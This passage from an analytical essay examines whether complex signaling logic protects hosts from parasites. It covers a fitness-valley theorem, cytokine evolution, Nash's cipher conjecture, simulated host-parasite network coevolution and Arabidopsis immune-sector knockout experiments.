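| Complex logic | $S_2$ lowered | $S_2$ unchanged | $S_2$ raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| $S_1$ lowered | 1.1 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| $S_1$ unchanged | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| $S_1$ raised | 1.1 | 0.8 | 1.1 |

Now any single change from the middle reduces a parasite's offspring by a fifth. Biologists call a map like this a fitness landscape. The low cells between the middle and the corners form a fitness valley, which a population has to cross to reach higher fitness. Lowering $S_1$ is harmful on its own but helpful once $S_2$ has changed too. This reversal, called sign epistasis, creates the valley.

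The published formulas don't quite produce the second grid. They use a three-valued logic that treats an unchanged signal as unknown, so the rule meant to penalize single changes never applies. The intended landscape is still clear, because the text describes five peaks, one in the middle and one at each corner.

### The theorem

With $n$ signals, the grid becomes an $n$-dimensional hypercube with $3^n$ cells. Chastain and colleagues give the host a logic with three rules:

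1. If no signal has changed, respond as usual.
2. If some signals have changed but at least one has not, respond more strongly, which reduces the parasite's fitness by $\delta$.
3. If every signal has changed, respond more weakly, which raises the parasite's fitness by $s$.

Only the corners of the hypercube benefit the parasite. With three signals, the cube has 27 cells: the starting point in the middle, 8 corners and 18 valley cells.

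Checking these rules takes at most $2n-1$ elementary operations, so the host's machinery grows in proportion to the number of signals. The theorem is that the number of generations the parasites need can still grow exponentially with $n$. A host could add signals one at a time, each requiring a modest, steady amount of extra machinery, and each would multiply the number of generations the parasites need.

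The proof follows the descendants of a parasite that has stepped into the valley. Each of them leaves $\lambda = 1-\delta$ offspring on average, so after $k$ generations the expected number of descendants is $\lambda^k$, and the chance that any are left can't be higher than that. A lineage that gains one change per generation has to last for about $n$ generations. Gaining many changes at once is no shortcut, because simultaneous mutations are themselves exponentially rare. For $N$ parasites with mutation rate $\mu$, this gives a waiting time of at least

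$$T \geq \frac{(1/\lambda)^{\Omega(n-1)}}{N\mu},$$

where $\Omega(n-1)$ stands for an exponent that grows at least in proportion to $n-1$.

This guarantee is weak for any plausible number of signals. If partial tampering reduces a parasite's offspring by 10 percent, $N\mu$ is 1,000 and the exponent is exactly $n-1$, the guaranteed wait is less than one generation unless the host has at least 67 signals. Actual waits are much longer, because the bound includes only how hard it is for a lineage to survive, not how rarely the right mutations arise.

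The theorem also shows only that one such logic exists. Most complicated logics might offer no protection of this kind, and this one isn't very complicated. It works because it is all-or-nothing, like a cell that responds only when all its messengers are present. Co-released or pulsed signals could have this property if cells ignored incomplete imitations. But the proof also requires that partial tampering harm the parasite. If the host merely ignored partial tampering, parasites with incomplete changes would survive as well as any others, and their descendants could accumulate the remaining changes gradually.

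### How long the parasites would take

Consider a million parasites, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being born with any given signal newly altered. The expected number born in each generation with all $n$ signals altered at once is

$$10^6 \times \left(\frac{1}{1000}\right)^n.$$

That is one per generation for two signals, one per thousand generations for three and one per million generations for four.

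This calculation is correct only if every partly altered parasite dies without offspring. Otherwise some parasites inherit a few of the changes and need only the rest. The table adds up all the routes by which a fully altered parasite can arise, on the assumption that mutations never reverse:

| Signals | Partial tampering is lethal | It halves offspring | It cuts offspring by a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
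| 2 | 1 per generation | 3 per generation | 19 per generation |
| 3 | 1 per 1,000 generations | 1 per 77 generations | 1 per 2 generations |
| 4 | 1 per million generations | 1 per 13,000 generations | 1 per 49 generations |
| 6 | 1 per trillion generations | 1 per 214 million generations | 1 per 18,000 generations |

If the parasites go through one generation a day, a host with six signals is safe for about 2.7 billion years when partial tampering is lethal, but for only about 50 years when it cuts offspring by a tenth. The number of signals is therefore a poor guide to a host's safety unless we also know how badly a failed attempt hurts the parasite. A new, fully altered parasite can also die out by bad luck. With a 20 percent advantage, it founds a lasting lineage about 31 percent of the time, so successful takeovers are roughly three times rarer than the table's figures.

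The survivors matter so much because large populations cross valleys differently from small ones. As *Accessibility percolation in random fitness landscapes* (2019) explains, chance can spread a harmful mutation through an entire small population, which then evolves from that lower fitness. In a large population, a few carriers persist for a while, and one of them gains the next mutation before its lineage dies out, so most of the population never enters the valley. Biologists call this stochastic tunneling. In the simulations of *The pace of evolution across fitness valleys* (2010), it became almost certain once $N\mu$ exceeded 1. In the example above, $N\mu$ is 1,000.

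Real parasites may have further advantages. Genetically identical individuals often differ in fitness, and in the simulations in *Fitness variation in isogenic populations leads to a novel evolutionary mechanism*, differences that lasted several generations weakened selection against the intermediates and sped up the crossing. Parasites may also have an easier target. *The competition between simple and complex evolutionary trajectories in asexual populations* (Ochs and Desai, 2015) models populations that can either take an immediate improvement or cross a fitness valley to a better one. Parasites face that choice when a host has one well-defended signal and one simple signal, and losing control of the simple signal might harm the host just as much.

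### When a large population wins

The 2012 version of the paper also compares the simple and complex logics by population size. On the simple, two-signal slope, Chastain and colleagues estimate that the parasites need about

$$\tau_{\text{simple}} = \frac{1}{\mu\sqrt{N}}$$

generations. On the complex landscape, a small population needs about

$$\tau_{\text{complex}} = \frac{e^{(N-1)\delta}}{\mu},$$

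because the harmful first change has to spread to every parasite by chance, which becomes exponentially less likely as the population grows. They conclude that the complex logic takes far longer to subvert as $N$ gets large.

But the second formula applies only when $N$ is below $\frac{1}{\delta}\log\frac{\delta^2}{\mu s}$. With the fitness values in the grid above and a mutation rate of 1 in 1,000, that limit is about 26 parasites. Larger populations tunnel, so the exponential growth with $N$ stops at population sizes far below that of a typical infection.

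Chastain and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison can even reverse. When the population is extremely large and failed tampering costs little, parasites with both changes appear immediately, and the complex logic can fall faster than the simple one. They describe this as an exponential speedup, based on a third formula:

$$\tau'_{\text{complex}} = \log\left(\frac{s+\delta}{N\mu^2}\right).$$

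For a million parasites with a mutation rate of 1 in 1,000, $N\mu^2$ is 1, and the formula gives a negative number of generations whenever $s+\delta$ is less than 1. A waiting time can't be negative, so the formula must be wrong here, and the size of the speedup it predicts is unreliable. A smaller reversal is still plausible, because parasites with both changes have to displace parasites with one change, which are nearly as fit on the simple slope but weak competitors on the complex landscape.

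The 2018 version leaves this analysis out. It argues that even large populations with high mutation rates struggle to cross long valleys, because they don't have enough members to explore every path. That is true if the valley is long enough, but the proof covers only "small enough adversary populations". With two signals and a million parasites, the valley barely hinders the parasites.

### Conserved cytokines and fast-evolving receptors

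If parasites can't learn to manipulate a signaling system, the host has little reason to keep changing it. The theory predicts that well-defended control logic will stay much the same over long periods, while other parts of the immune system change quickly. In 2012, Chastain and colleagues pointed out that mice are good models of human immune signaling even though the two lineages separated 75 million years ago. In the later version, they argued that many cytokines, particularly those that direct helper T cells, have changed little among mammals. By contrast, the genes for antibodies and for the proteins that display fragments of microbes to immune cells have evolved rapidly.

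They considered two other explanations. The first is that mammals haven't had time to diverge, which they rejected with good reason, since the fast-evolving genes have diverged. The second is that the control logic is too fragile to change. They rejected this because a fragile system couldn't fight off most pathogens, but that argument is less convincing, since a system can withstand pathogens well and still break when a mutation alters one of its parts.

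The genetic evidence has also become harder to reconcile with their account, and some of it fit poorly from the start. They cite *Fast evolution of interleukin-2 in mammals and positive selection in ruminants* (2000) as evidence that selection has preserved the cytokine interleukin-2 in most mammals. Selection can remove many harmful mutations from a gene that is still changing quickly, so the preservation they describe is compatible with fast evolution, but interleukin-2 is then a poor example of a signal that has stayed the same.

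Hagai, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Gene expression variability across cells and species shapes innate immunity*, exposed skin cells from humans, macaques, rats and mice to a synthetic molecule that resembles viral genetic material, and compared how strongly 955 genes responded in each species. The responses of cytokines and their receptors had diverged significantly faster than those of the genes that regulate the immune response inside cells. Immune cells from mice, rats, rabbits and pigs showed a similar pattern. These experiments concern the fast, general response to infection, not the helper T cells that Chastain and colleagues emphasized. However, Hagai, Chen and colleagues interpret rapid change in cytokines as a successful strategy against pathogens, which is nearly the opposite of the earlier argument.

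Gene sequences show much the same division. *Divergence in Coding Sequence and Expression of Different Functional Categories* (Zhong, Lundberg and Råberg, 2021) compared 313 immune genes in wild bank voles and yellow-necked mice. Genes for cytokines and for receptors that recognize microbes differed more between the species than a random set of other genes did, while genes that relay signals inside cells differed less. *Genetic comparisons of interleukin-17 reveal a framework for complex signaling evolution* (Cho, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found signs of selection for change in nine of the twelve primate proteins in one cytokine family and its receptors.

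Other analyses favor conservation for some cytokines, but they contradict a general claim that cytokines are conserved. *Interleukins and Interleukin Receptors Evolutionary History and Origin* reports that selection has mostly preserved interleukins 2, 4 and 10 but has favored change in interleukins 1 and 6. The review *Evolution of γ chain cytokines* describes the evidence on interleukins 2 and 4 as conflicting, but finds that a receptor component shared by six cytokines is strongly conserved.

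The theory could still hold, because the theorem concerns the logic of the signals, not the molecules that carry them. A cytokine can change shape and still have the same effect on the cells that receive it. Koyanagi, Kerns and colleagues (2010), in *Diversifying selection and functional analysis of interleukin-4 suggests antagonism-driven evolution*, found a good example in interleukin-4, which helps mammals fight parasitic worms. Across 28 species, selection had favored change at 15 positions in the protein, clustered where it attaches to its receptors. They then tested versions of the protein from two kinds of mice, which differed at five positions in or next to one of those areas. Both versions bound the receptor equally well and had the same effects on cells. They suggest that the protein has been evading a molecule that parasites use to block it, though nobody has identified one.

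Gene sequences are therefore weak evidence for or against defensive complexity. A better test would measure whether the same combinations of cytokines produce the same responses in different species, and then whether parasites have failed to control the combinations whose effects stayed the same. The limited evidence on parasites' targets is discouraging. Hagai and colleagues found that viruses interact more often with immune proteins whose responses are conserved, and that the viral proteins used to subvert immunity have especially conserved targets. These host proteins tend to interact with many others, so the host may be unable to change them without damaging itself. They look more like the exposed hubs of a bow-tie network than like signals that parasites have stopped targeting.

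### Adversaries that know more

Immunologists have had great trouble working out the rules of the immune system, and Chastain and colleagues suggest that defensive complexity may be part of the reason. They write that rules difficult for pathogens to exploit might also be difficult for "immunologists to understand". Del Giudice later made the same point about neuroscientists.

The theorem doesn't support this suggestion. The logic in the proof is easy to understand because it consists of three short rules. Parasites have trouble with it because they usually change one signal at a time and die out if that doesn't help. An immunologist can change several signals at once, record the result and try again. An adversary that began by changing every signal would succeed on its first attempt, because it would benefit at every corner of the hypercube. Some real immune rules may well be hard for both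 parasites and scientists, but the reason would have to come from outside the theorem.

Cryptographers assume a much more knowledgeable adversary than the one in this model. Chastain and colleagues were inspired by the mathematician John Nash's 1955 letter to the US National Security Agency, which Gwern Branwen's website reproduces in *John Nash on cryptography*. Nash conjectured that for almost all sufficiently complex ciphers, the work needed to find the key grows exponentially with the key's length. He required this to hold even when the enemy "knows everything but the key being used". The adversary in the biological game knows nothing, and the host has no separate key. Its only secret is its logic, which every member of its species shares and which, if the conservation argument is right, has hardly changed in 75 million years. A cipher that relied on such a secret would become insecure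 as soon as one enemy worked it out.

Chastain and colleagues write that Nash was right. They also write, mistakenly, that mathematicians have proved it difficult to factor large numbers, the problem that protects the RSA cipher. Nash himself wrote that he couldn't prove his conjecture and didn't expect anyone else to. His own cipher shows that a system can look complex and still be insecure. The agency rejected it, and an internal memo judged that it "affords only limited security". Decades later, in *The Cryptography of John Nash*, the cryptographers Rivest and Shamir described attacks that they and their students had devised. With 256 storage positions, the cipher has a key of almost 4,000 bits, far too long to guess. But an attacker who can choose messages and see how the machine encrypts them can separate the effects of its parts, even though the parts interact in complicated ways. For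 $n$ positions, the attack needs an amount of data that grows roughly as $n^2$ and a computing time that grows no faster than a power of $n$.

An adversary that can inspect the host's control logic has an even easier task because it can calculate the winning combination without trying any others. One that can calculate the effect of every small change at once, as gradient descent does, is in between. The gradient leads straight up if the fitness landscape is a slope, but it would lead nowhere in the middle of the theorem's hypercube, where every small change is harmful. An attacker with a computer can still start from many other points and abandon the bad ones. The theorem doesn't apply to this attacker because failed attempts leave it no worse off.

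It also does not apply to an adversary that only reads signals, as many monitors of neural networks do. The valley exists because incomplete tampering provokes a response that harms the parasite, but reading provokes none. In the model, the cue sets the normal value of each signal, so an eavesdropper may learn something from the first signal it detects and more from each additional one.

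## What simulated signaling networks evolve when parasites interfere

Several groups have simulated hosts whose signaling networks mutate and parasites that evolve in response, to see which networks selection would produce. Some hosts evolved more distributed networks, while others evolved a simpler defense or stopped relying on the signal altogether. The outcome depended largely on how the parasite attacked and what the host had to keep doing.

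### Networks that can lose a protein

Salathé and Soyer (2008), in *Parasites lead to evolution of robustness against gene loss*, modeled a signaling network as a set of proteins that switch between an active and an inactive form. The active fraction $p_i$ of protein $i$ changes according to

$$\frac{dp_i}{dt} = (1-p_i)\Big(s_i+\sum_j k_{ij}\,p_j\Big) - p_i\sum_j l_{ij}\,p_j,$$

where $k_{ij}$ and $l_{ij}$ are the strengths with which protein $j$ activates or deactivates protein $i$. The outside signal $s_i$ reaches only one protein, the receptor. The activity of another protein, the effector, is the network's response.

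Each run began with 1,000 identical hosts, whose signaling network had a receptor, an effector and two proteins in between, with random connections. Each of the 1,000 parasites had a single gene that determined which host protein it silenced. Silencing a protein cut all its connections and those of any near-copies. Parasites could not target the receptor or effector, because a host in this model could never recover from losing either. Hosts had more offspring if their response stayed close to the founder's, and parasites had more if they pushed it away. Over 2,000 generations, hosts could rewire proteins, lose them, or gain them up to a total of ten, while parasites could only change targets.

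To measure robustness, Salathé and Soyer deleted the proteins between receptor and effector one at a time and averaged the effect on fitness:

$$R=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left(e^{-d_i}-e^{-d}\right)$$

Here $m$ is the number of proteins that could be deleted, $d$ is the distance between the intact network's response and the founder's, and $d_i$ is that distance after the loss of protein $i$. A score of 0 means that losing a protein makes no difference, and a score of −1 means that the loss destroys the host's fitness.

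The simulations evolved ten founders under parasites and under several alternative conditions. In one, a drug in the environment silenced one protein in every host and changed its target at regular intervals. In another, the response hosts had to produce kept changing.

| Condition | Average robustness score |
|---|---|
| Coevolving parasites | −0.35 |
| Drug that changes target every 200, 50 or 1 generations | −0.45, −0.40, −0.38 |
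| Required response that changes every 200 or 50 generations | −0.80, −0.85 |
| Mutation alone, at the usual rate or ten times that | −0.99, −0.97 |

Networks that evolved with parasites usually kept working after losing a protein, while those that evolved under mutation alone almost always failed. Losing a protein still reduced the fitness of the networks that evolved with parasites by an average of about a third of the maximum.

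The drug produced nearly as much robustness as the parasites did. Parasites had a somewhat stronger effect in individual runs, with seven of the ten scoring −0.3 or better, compared with three of ten for the drug that changed target every 50 generations. But most of the robustness seems to come from repeatedly losing proteins, whether or not an evolving adversary causes the losses. The drug's targets did depend on the hosts, because at each change it switched to the protein that was then most common among them, or to the second most common if it was already attacking that one. None of these conditions silenced proteins purely at random, the way dropout silences units in a neural network.

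The full study had 284 runs, from 63 founding networks at four levels of virulence. Virulence sets how much a disrupted response reduces the host's fitness. In 40 percent of the runs, the hosts never escaped the parasites and robustness did not evolve. Salathé and Soyer found nothing about the founding networks that predicted which hosts would escape.

These parasites could only block signals, not forge them. The earlier calculation with several messengers showed that signals may be easier to forge in a system that keeps working when one part is blocked, so robustness to gene loss is not a general defense against hijacking.

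### Spare copies and robust wiring

A network can tolerate the loss of a protein because another protein does the same job (redundancy) or because of how its parts are connected (architecture-based robustness). In the second case, for example, a protein might raise the response directly but also activate another protein that lowers it. Losing the first protein removes both effects, so the response may change only slightly, although neither protein is a copy of the other.

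Both kinds evolved in the simulations. An exact copy of a protein didn't help against a parasite, because silencing spread to near-copies, so a duplicate had to change its connections before it could serve as a backup. The robustness score doesn't account for this because it is calculated by removing one protein at a time. Two identical proteins could therefore look robust even though a single parasite would silence both.

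Salathé and Soyer then let some of the robust populations evolve for another 2,000 generations without parasites, selecting only for the founder's response. In each population, robustness either almost disappeared or barely changed. The networks that lost it also shrank, which suggests they had relied on redundant proteins. Those that kept it stayed about the same size, which suggests their robustness came from their wiring.

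Selection can't preserve a protein whose loss has too little effect on fitness. In a population of 1,000, chance outweighs selection once the effect is less than about 0.1 percent. A redundant network has many proteins below this threshold. In a network with robust wiring, losing any one protein might reduce fitness by 5 percent. That is little enough to count as robust, but it is 50 times the threshold, so selection preserves every protein.

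Extra proteins required no energy in this model, unlike in a real organism. Redundancy disappeared because mutations deleted proteins twice as often as they duplicated them. Salathé and Soyer chose this ratio to reflect the view that most mutations are harmful.

Salathé and Soyer suggest that robust wiring could be a sign of past interference if it outlasts the parasites that selected for it. But the drug also produced robustness that sometimes lasted. Among populations that had reached a score of at least −0.5, 57 percent stayed above that level after the parasites were gone, compared with 37.5 percent after the drug that changed target every 50 generations. With ten runs of each, those percentages must be four of seven and three of eight. That difference is too small to tell the two histories apart.

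Robustness that comes from a network's wiring may also be harder to understand than robustness that comes from spare copies. *Networked buffering* compares purely redundant simulated protein systems with "degenerate" ones, whose parts overlap in some functions and differ in others. The degenerate systems were more robust, but this advantage disappeared when only proteins directly related to the lost function could compensate. Their extra robustness therefore came from adjustments that spread through the system. An investigator who removed one part and examined only its nearest substitutes would miss most of the compensation.

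### Why very harmful parasites can prevent robustness

Salathé and Soyer found that robustness evolved less often when parasites were highly virulent, even though more virulent parasites should select for it more strongly. The hosts that did escape under high virulence tended to be more robust than those that escaped under low virulence.

Milder parasites seem to favor robust networks because they allow the host population to become more diverse. Early in a run, most parasites silence one of the two proteins between the receptor and the effector. Almost any new variant of the network still uses those proteins, so when parasites are very harmful, the variant usually dies out before it can improve further. With milder parasites, a few variants survive. Parasites with other targets can then live on these variants, which reduces the pressure on the two original proteins and lets still more variants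 survive. The host population then contains many kinds of wiring at once, some of them robust.

The number of distinct networks in a population was closely related to its robustness, with an average $R^2$ of 0.83. Diversity typically rose before host fitness did, which fits this explanation, but Salathé and Soyer didn't test the explanation by controlling diversity directly. Faster parasite evolution made robustness less likely, but hosts could still evolve it when parasites evolved up to 20 times as fast as the hosts.

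### Hosts that stop relying on the signal

Salathé and Soyer's simulated hosts had to keep responding to an outside signal, but a real host can instead leave its defense on all the time. An inducible defense, which starts only when the host detects an infection, saves energy and limits damage to the host's own tissues. A constitutive (always-on) defense loses those benefits, but a parasite gains little by blocking a signal that the defense doesn't need.

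Schrom, Prada and Graham (2018), in *Immune signaling networks*, simulated hosts that could evolve always-on or inducible defenses while a coevolving parasite disrupted their immune signaling. The hosts evolved always-on defenses even when an inducible defense would have been better in theory. Few networks were both inducible and robust to disruption. Hosts often had to pass through vulnerable intermediate forms to reach one, so here a fitness valley held back the hosts instead of the parasites.

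The few networks that were both inducible and robust had many parallel signaling pathways with few connections between them. This wiring is distributed, because no single pathway is essential, but the pathways are separate enough that it should be possible to study each one alone.

Martin and Tate (2023), in *Pleiotropy promotes the evolution of inducible immune responses*, found a similar pattern with a later version of the model. They simulated 500 hosts for 500 generations, with 100 runs for each condition. Parasites could raise or lower the activity of one signaling protein, so they could forge signals as well as block them. Hosts lost fitness if they had too many parasites, made immune proteins when uninfected, or had networks of more than ten proteins. Without further constraints, most hosts evolved largely always-on defenses, whether their chance of infection was 10, 50 or 90 percent.

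More frequent infection led to larger networks with more separate paths from the detector to the effector, while the share of possible connections in use stayed about the same. This again looks more like the addition of parallel paths than a general increase in connection density. But when Martin and Tate deleted one signaling protein, the immune response changed more in the networks that evolved under frequent infection than in those from hosts with a 10 percent chance of infection. The rarely infected hosts had weak, mostly constant responses that the deletion could barely change, so a host can score as very robust on this measure because it responds so little.

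Always-on defense was common, but populations with mostly inducible defenses were fitter at higher infection rates. Martin and Tate conclude that always-on defense is a local fitness peak that is easy to reach. Selection by parasites can therefore leave a network with a simple defense that works reasonably well, even if a more complicated one would work better.

Parasites can also push hosts toward always-on defense without interfering with their internal signals. In *Coevolutionary feedback elevates constitutive immune defence*, Kamiya, Oña and colleagues (2016) modeled a fixed network of four proteins, including a receptor that detects parasites. In the version where parasites could evolve to evade the receptor, it recognized only parasites whose ten-position sequence matched its own in at least six positions. Populations of 2,000 hosts and 2,000 parasites evolved for 10,000 generations,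 with 20 runs per condition.

When infection was common, the parasites diversified until the receptor missed many of them, and hosts invested more in always-on defense. Hosts did not make this shift in response to parasites that evolved to evade the proteins that kill them. Parasites evaded the receptor most when hosts relied most on detection. When the induced response was slow, and therefore less useful, parasites gained less by avoiding the receptor, and it detected more of them.

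These results are not entirely independent, because all three immune models derive from the kind of network model that Salathé and Soyer used. Kamiya and colleagues also fixed which proteins could interact, so their hosts could evolve stronger or weaker connections but not new pathways.

### When one component has two jobs

Many immune proteins also help control growth or development, which limits how freely they can evolve. Martin and Tate's 2023 study included four versions of this constraint on one signaling protein. Two of them, random fixed connections and a slower mutation rate, had little effect on how hosts defended themselves.

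The largest change came when the protein had a fixed connection that suppressed the effector. At infection rates of 50 and 90 percent, these hosts often evolved inducible defenses and were fitter than hosts without the constraint. Martin and Tate suggest that uncontrolled suppression would let infections kill the host, so selection favored new connections that could overcome it when needed. The resulting response depended on the constrained protein, which made that protein a potential weak point. Deleting it did more harm than deleting another signaling protein.

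Martin and Tate (2024), in *Pleiotropy alleviates the fitness costs associated with resource allocation trade-offs*, then gave each host two signaling networks, one for immunity and one for development. In some hosts, both networks controlled the same effector, while in others each had its own. Hosts with independent effectors were fitter in most conditions when the two types evolved separately, but hosts with a shared effector usually won when the types competed directly. They lost most contests, however, when infection came after development and resources were plentiful. Martin and Tate attribute the shared-effector hosts' wins to their more consistent fitness. These hosts were also more robust to losing a signaling protein in most conditions.

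The hosts with shared effectors also evolved fewer of the possible connections within their networks. A robust network can therefore be more centralized and less densely connected than others. But the parasites in this model could attack only signaling proteins, not the effector, so the simulation doesn't show that the shared core of a real bow-tie network would be safe.

### Where defenses and feedback evolve

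Parasites can also affect where in a network a defense evolves. Shin and MacCarthy (2016), in *Potential for evolution of complex defense strategies*, simulated viruses that enter a cell by matching one of its surface receptors. Hosts could make five kinds of receptor but needed only one or three of them, depending on the simulation. Hosts could resist by changing a receptor's shape or by changing which receptors their genes produced.

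When a virus's binding to a receptor involved few amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, hosts defended themselves mainly by changing the receptor. When it involved more, viruses tended to specialize in one receptor, and the potential for resistance shifted toward gene regulation, because a host can stop a specialized virus by switching off the receptor it targets and using another. But Shin and MacCarthy think viruses in nature have usually relied on simple binding, which keeps the arms race focused on changes to the receptor.

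Parasites can also affect where a network evolves negative feedback, in which a response activates something that turns it back down. *How the Structure of Signaling Regulation Evolves* (Asgari and Tate, 2024) modeled an immune pathway that could evolve feedback at the receptor, the final response or both. Feedback on the final response evolved under a wide range of conditions. Feedback on the receptor did not evolve while the receptor and the pathogen were coevolving. When Asgari and Tate fixed the receptor so that it always detected the pathogen and let the signaling proteins lose activity over time, receptor feedback evolved in nine of ten runs. It evolved in all ten when the receptor alone kept its activity. An arms race at the receptor can therefore keep one layer of regulation from evolving and leave the network simpler.

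Different proteins also sometimes filled the same role. When Asgari and Tate made the immune response more harmful to the host, two of ten runs produced no working pathway. In two others, the usual regulator turned the response down. In the remaining six, the protein that normally activated the response inhibited it instead. Knowing which protein provides feedback in one network would therefore not reliably show which one does so in another, even if both networks faced the same selection.

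Hosts may also favor feedback near the final response for reasons unrelated to parasite evolution. In *Positioning of negative feedback loops within immune signaling pathways*, Asgari and Tate (2025) modeled two fruit fly immune pathways with random fluctuations in protein numbers and repeatedly exposed the simulated hosts to bacteria that did not evolve. In one pathway, most runs evolved strong feedback on the final response, sometimes with strong feedback on the receptor too. In the other, only feedback on the final response became strong. Feedback on the receptor amplified the random fluctuations, which made infection harder to control. Feedback near the end of a pathway is therefore not good evidence that parasite evolution shaped it.

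### Parasites that copy the host's output

A cuckoo finch lays eggs that resemble its host's. It only has to match what the host's internal signals produce, without altering the signals themselves. Shin and MacCarthy (2015), in *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks*, modeled this kind of mimicry with 200 hosts and 200 parasites. Each had a network of ten genes that regulated one another, and the pattern of gene activity was its output.

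If $D$ is the difference between a host's pattern and a parasite's, from 0 for identical to 1 for opposite, their fitnesses were

$$w_{\text{host}}=e^{-(1-D)/\alpha},\qquad w_{\text{parasite}}=e^{-D/\alpha}.$$

With $\alpha=0.1$, a host with the opposite pattern has a fitness of 1, while a host whose pattern is only halfway to the opposite has a fitness of about 0.007. Because a partial change brings so little fitness, selection favors networks in which one mutation can reverse the entire pattern. In a typical run, both populations were switching between a pattern and its opposite by about generation 100.

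Mimicry selects for nearly the reverse of what interference does. Salathé and Soyer's hosts, which faced interference, did best when their output stayed the same despite a change inside the network, whereas hosts facing mimicry do best when a small inherited change can transform the output. The sensitive points in this model are places where a mutation would alter a host's offspring, not places where a parasite can take control of a living host, and they don't show where the network stores information.

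After the populations had adapted, a random mutation in a connection had about an 8 percent chance of reversing the pattern. The sensitive connections, where a mutation could do this, were spread throughout the network at least as evenly as chance would predict. Once a mutation in a sensitive connection had reversed the pattern, that connection was usually no longer sensitive, and another became sensitive elsewhere. Shin and MacCarthy found that the overlap in sensitive connections between networks and their distant ancestors had dropped almost to the level of chance. A map of the sensitive connections would therefore soon be out of date, even though their total number stayed about the same.

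The rest of the network became more robust to mutation, but the output became less robust to disturbances in the genes' starting activity.

Modularity, the tendency of a network to form separate groups with many internal connections, did not increase under any condition Shin and MacCarthy tried with this model. Earlier researchers had found that modules and fixed control points could evolve when a network alternated between goals that shared smaller tasks. When Shin and MacCarthy used such goals, some lasting sensitive points appeared, but modularity still did not increase. In a version without parasites, where the required pattern reversed every 50 generations, no lasting sensitive points evolved. Repeatedly reversing the goal may therefore be enough to keep sensitivity moving, even without a parasite.

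### Parallel and tangled wiring

A prediction that a network will become "more distributed" could mean that it will have several separate pathways or that most of its parts will influence many others. If the pathways are separate, an investigator can block all but one and study what remains. This is harder to do when most parts influence many others, because each part's effect depends on the state of the rest, and blocking some changes what the others do.

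The immune simulations support parallel wiring more than tangled wiring. Salathé and Soyer's robust networks could be tangled, but their score measures only how well a network tolerates losing components. Shin and MacCarthy found scattered sensitivity and no modules, which is closer to tangled wiring, but their networks were selected for an output that changes. All these networks have roughly ten components or fewer, and larger ones might evolve differently.

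| Selection regime | Simulation | What evolved | More distributed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutation alone | Salathé and Soyer | Almost no tolerance to losing a protein | No |
| Parasites silence one protein and the host must keep its response | Salathé and Soyer | Redundancy or robust wiring, but no escape in 40 percent of runs | Often, but possibly not tangled |
| Parasites disrupt immune signals and the host can leave its defense on | Schrom and colleagues | Usually always-on defense | Only in the rare inducible, robust networks, which were parallel |
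| Parasites raise or lower a signaling protein and infection becomes more common | Martin and Tate, 2023 | Larger networks with more separate paths, mostly with always-on defense | Yes, in parallel |
| Immunity and development share an effector that parasites can't attack | Martin and Tate, 2024 | Fewer connections, often with more robustness | No, more centralized |
| Parasites evade the receptor | Kamiya and colleagues | More always-on defense | Not tested, because the layout was fixed |
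| Pathogens coevolve with the receptor and feedback can evolve | Asgari and Tate, 2024 | Feedback on the final response but not on the receptor | No |
| Viruses need a more complicated match to enter cells | Shin and MacCarthy, 2016 | A shift from changing receptors to regulating their genes | Partly, as defense moves into the gene network |
| Parasites copy the host's output | Shin and MacCarthy, 2015 | Scattered, moving sensitivity with no increase in modularity | Yes, for sensitivity to mutation |

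## Evidence from living organisms and rival explanations of complexity

Many of the simulated hosts evolved networks that could lose a protein and keep working. The best evidence on whether real networks can do this comes from plants. Plants have no antibodies, so they depend on inherited signaling pathways to detect and respond to parasites. Many parasites interfere with those pathways by delivering proteins into plant cells. Researchers can also breed plants that lack any combination of signaling genes, which is far harder with an animal's brain.

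### Knocking out signals one at a time and together

Tsuda, Sato and colleagues (2009), in *Network Properties of Robust Immunity in Plants*, studied *Arabidopsis thaliana*, a small weed that is the standard laboratory plant. They divided part of its immune signaling into four sectors, each of which stops working when one gene is disabled. Three of the sectors use the hormones salicylic acid, jasmonic acid and ethylene, and the fourth depends on a protein called PAD4. They bred plants with all 16 combinations of working and disabled sectors, infected the leaves with the bacterium *Pseudomonas syringae*, and counted the bacteria two days later.

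One experiment measured the immunity triggered when the plant detects the bacterial protein AvrRpt2. Losing the ethylene sector alone reduced this immunity by 1 percent, jasmonic acid by 13 percent, PAD4 by 14 percent and salicylic acid by 20 percent. These losses add up to 48 percent, but losing all four sectors together reduced immunity by about 80 percent.

The single knockouts gave the wrong impression because the sectors compensate for one another. Consider just two sectors, and let $A$ and $B$ equal 1 when a sector works and 0 when it doesn't. The plant's immunity is then

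$$I = aA + bB + cAB,$$

where $a$ and $b$ are what each sector contributes alone and $c$ is the effect of having both. Knocking out $B$ in an intact plant reduces immunity by $b + c$. If the sectors compensate for each other, $c$ is negative, and the knockout makes $B$ look less useful than it is.

Tsuda and colleagues estimated a contribution of 1.2 for PAD4, 0.8 for salicylic acid, and −0.8 for their interaction, on a scale where each unit is a tenfold reduction in bacteria. In a plant without the other two sectors, PAD4 alone would therefore reduce the bacteria about 16-fold and salicylic acid alone about 6-fold, but both together would reduce them only about 16-fold. Knocking out salicylic acid in that plant would seem to have no effect unless PAD4 were missing too.

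Part of the explanation is that the sectors suppress one another. *Network Modeling Reveals Prevalent Negative Regulatory Relationships between Signaling Sectors* (Sato, Tsuda and colleagues, 2010) found that inhibitory links are common in this network. The strongest sector suppresses the others while it works, and they become more active when something blocks it. Recording an intact plant's activity could therefore miss the backup as easily as a single knockout does. Sectors can also control some of the same genes. *Dual Regulation of Gene Expression Mediated by Extended MAPK Activation* (2013) reports that salicylic acid and a prolonged signal from a group of enzymes can regulate the same set of genes.

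Parasites can also exploit the inhibitory links. *P. syringae* makes coronatine, which imitates the active form of jasmonic acid and so suppresses the stronger salicylic acid sector. The links that help a plant when a signal is blocked therefore harm it when a signal is forged. Because of them, adding jasmonic acid made plants more vulnerable to this kind of bacterium, and biologists wrongly concluded that it works against immunity. Tsuda and colleagues found that the jasmonic acid sector contributes to immunity when the other sectors are missing.

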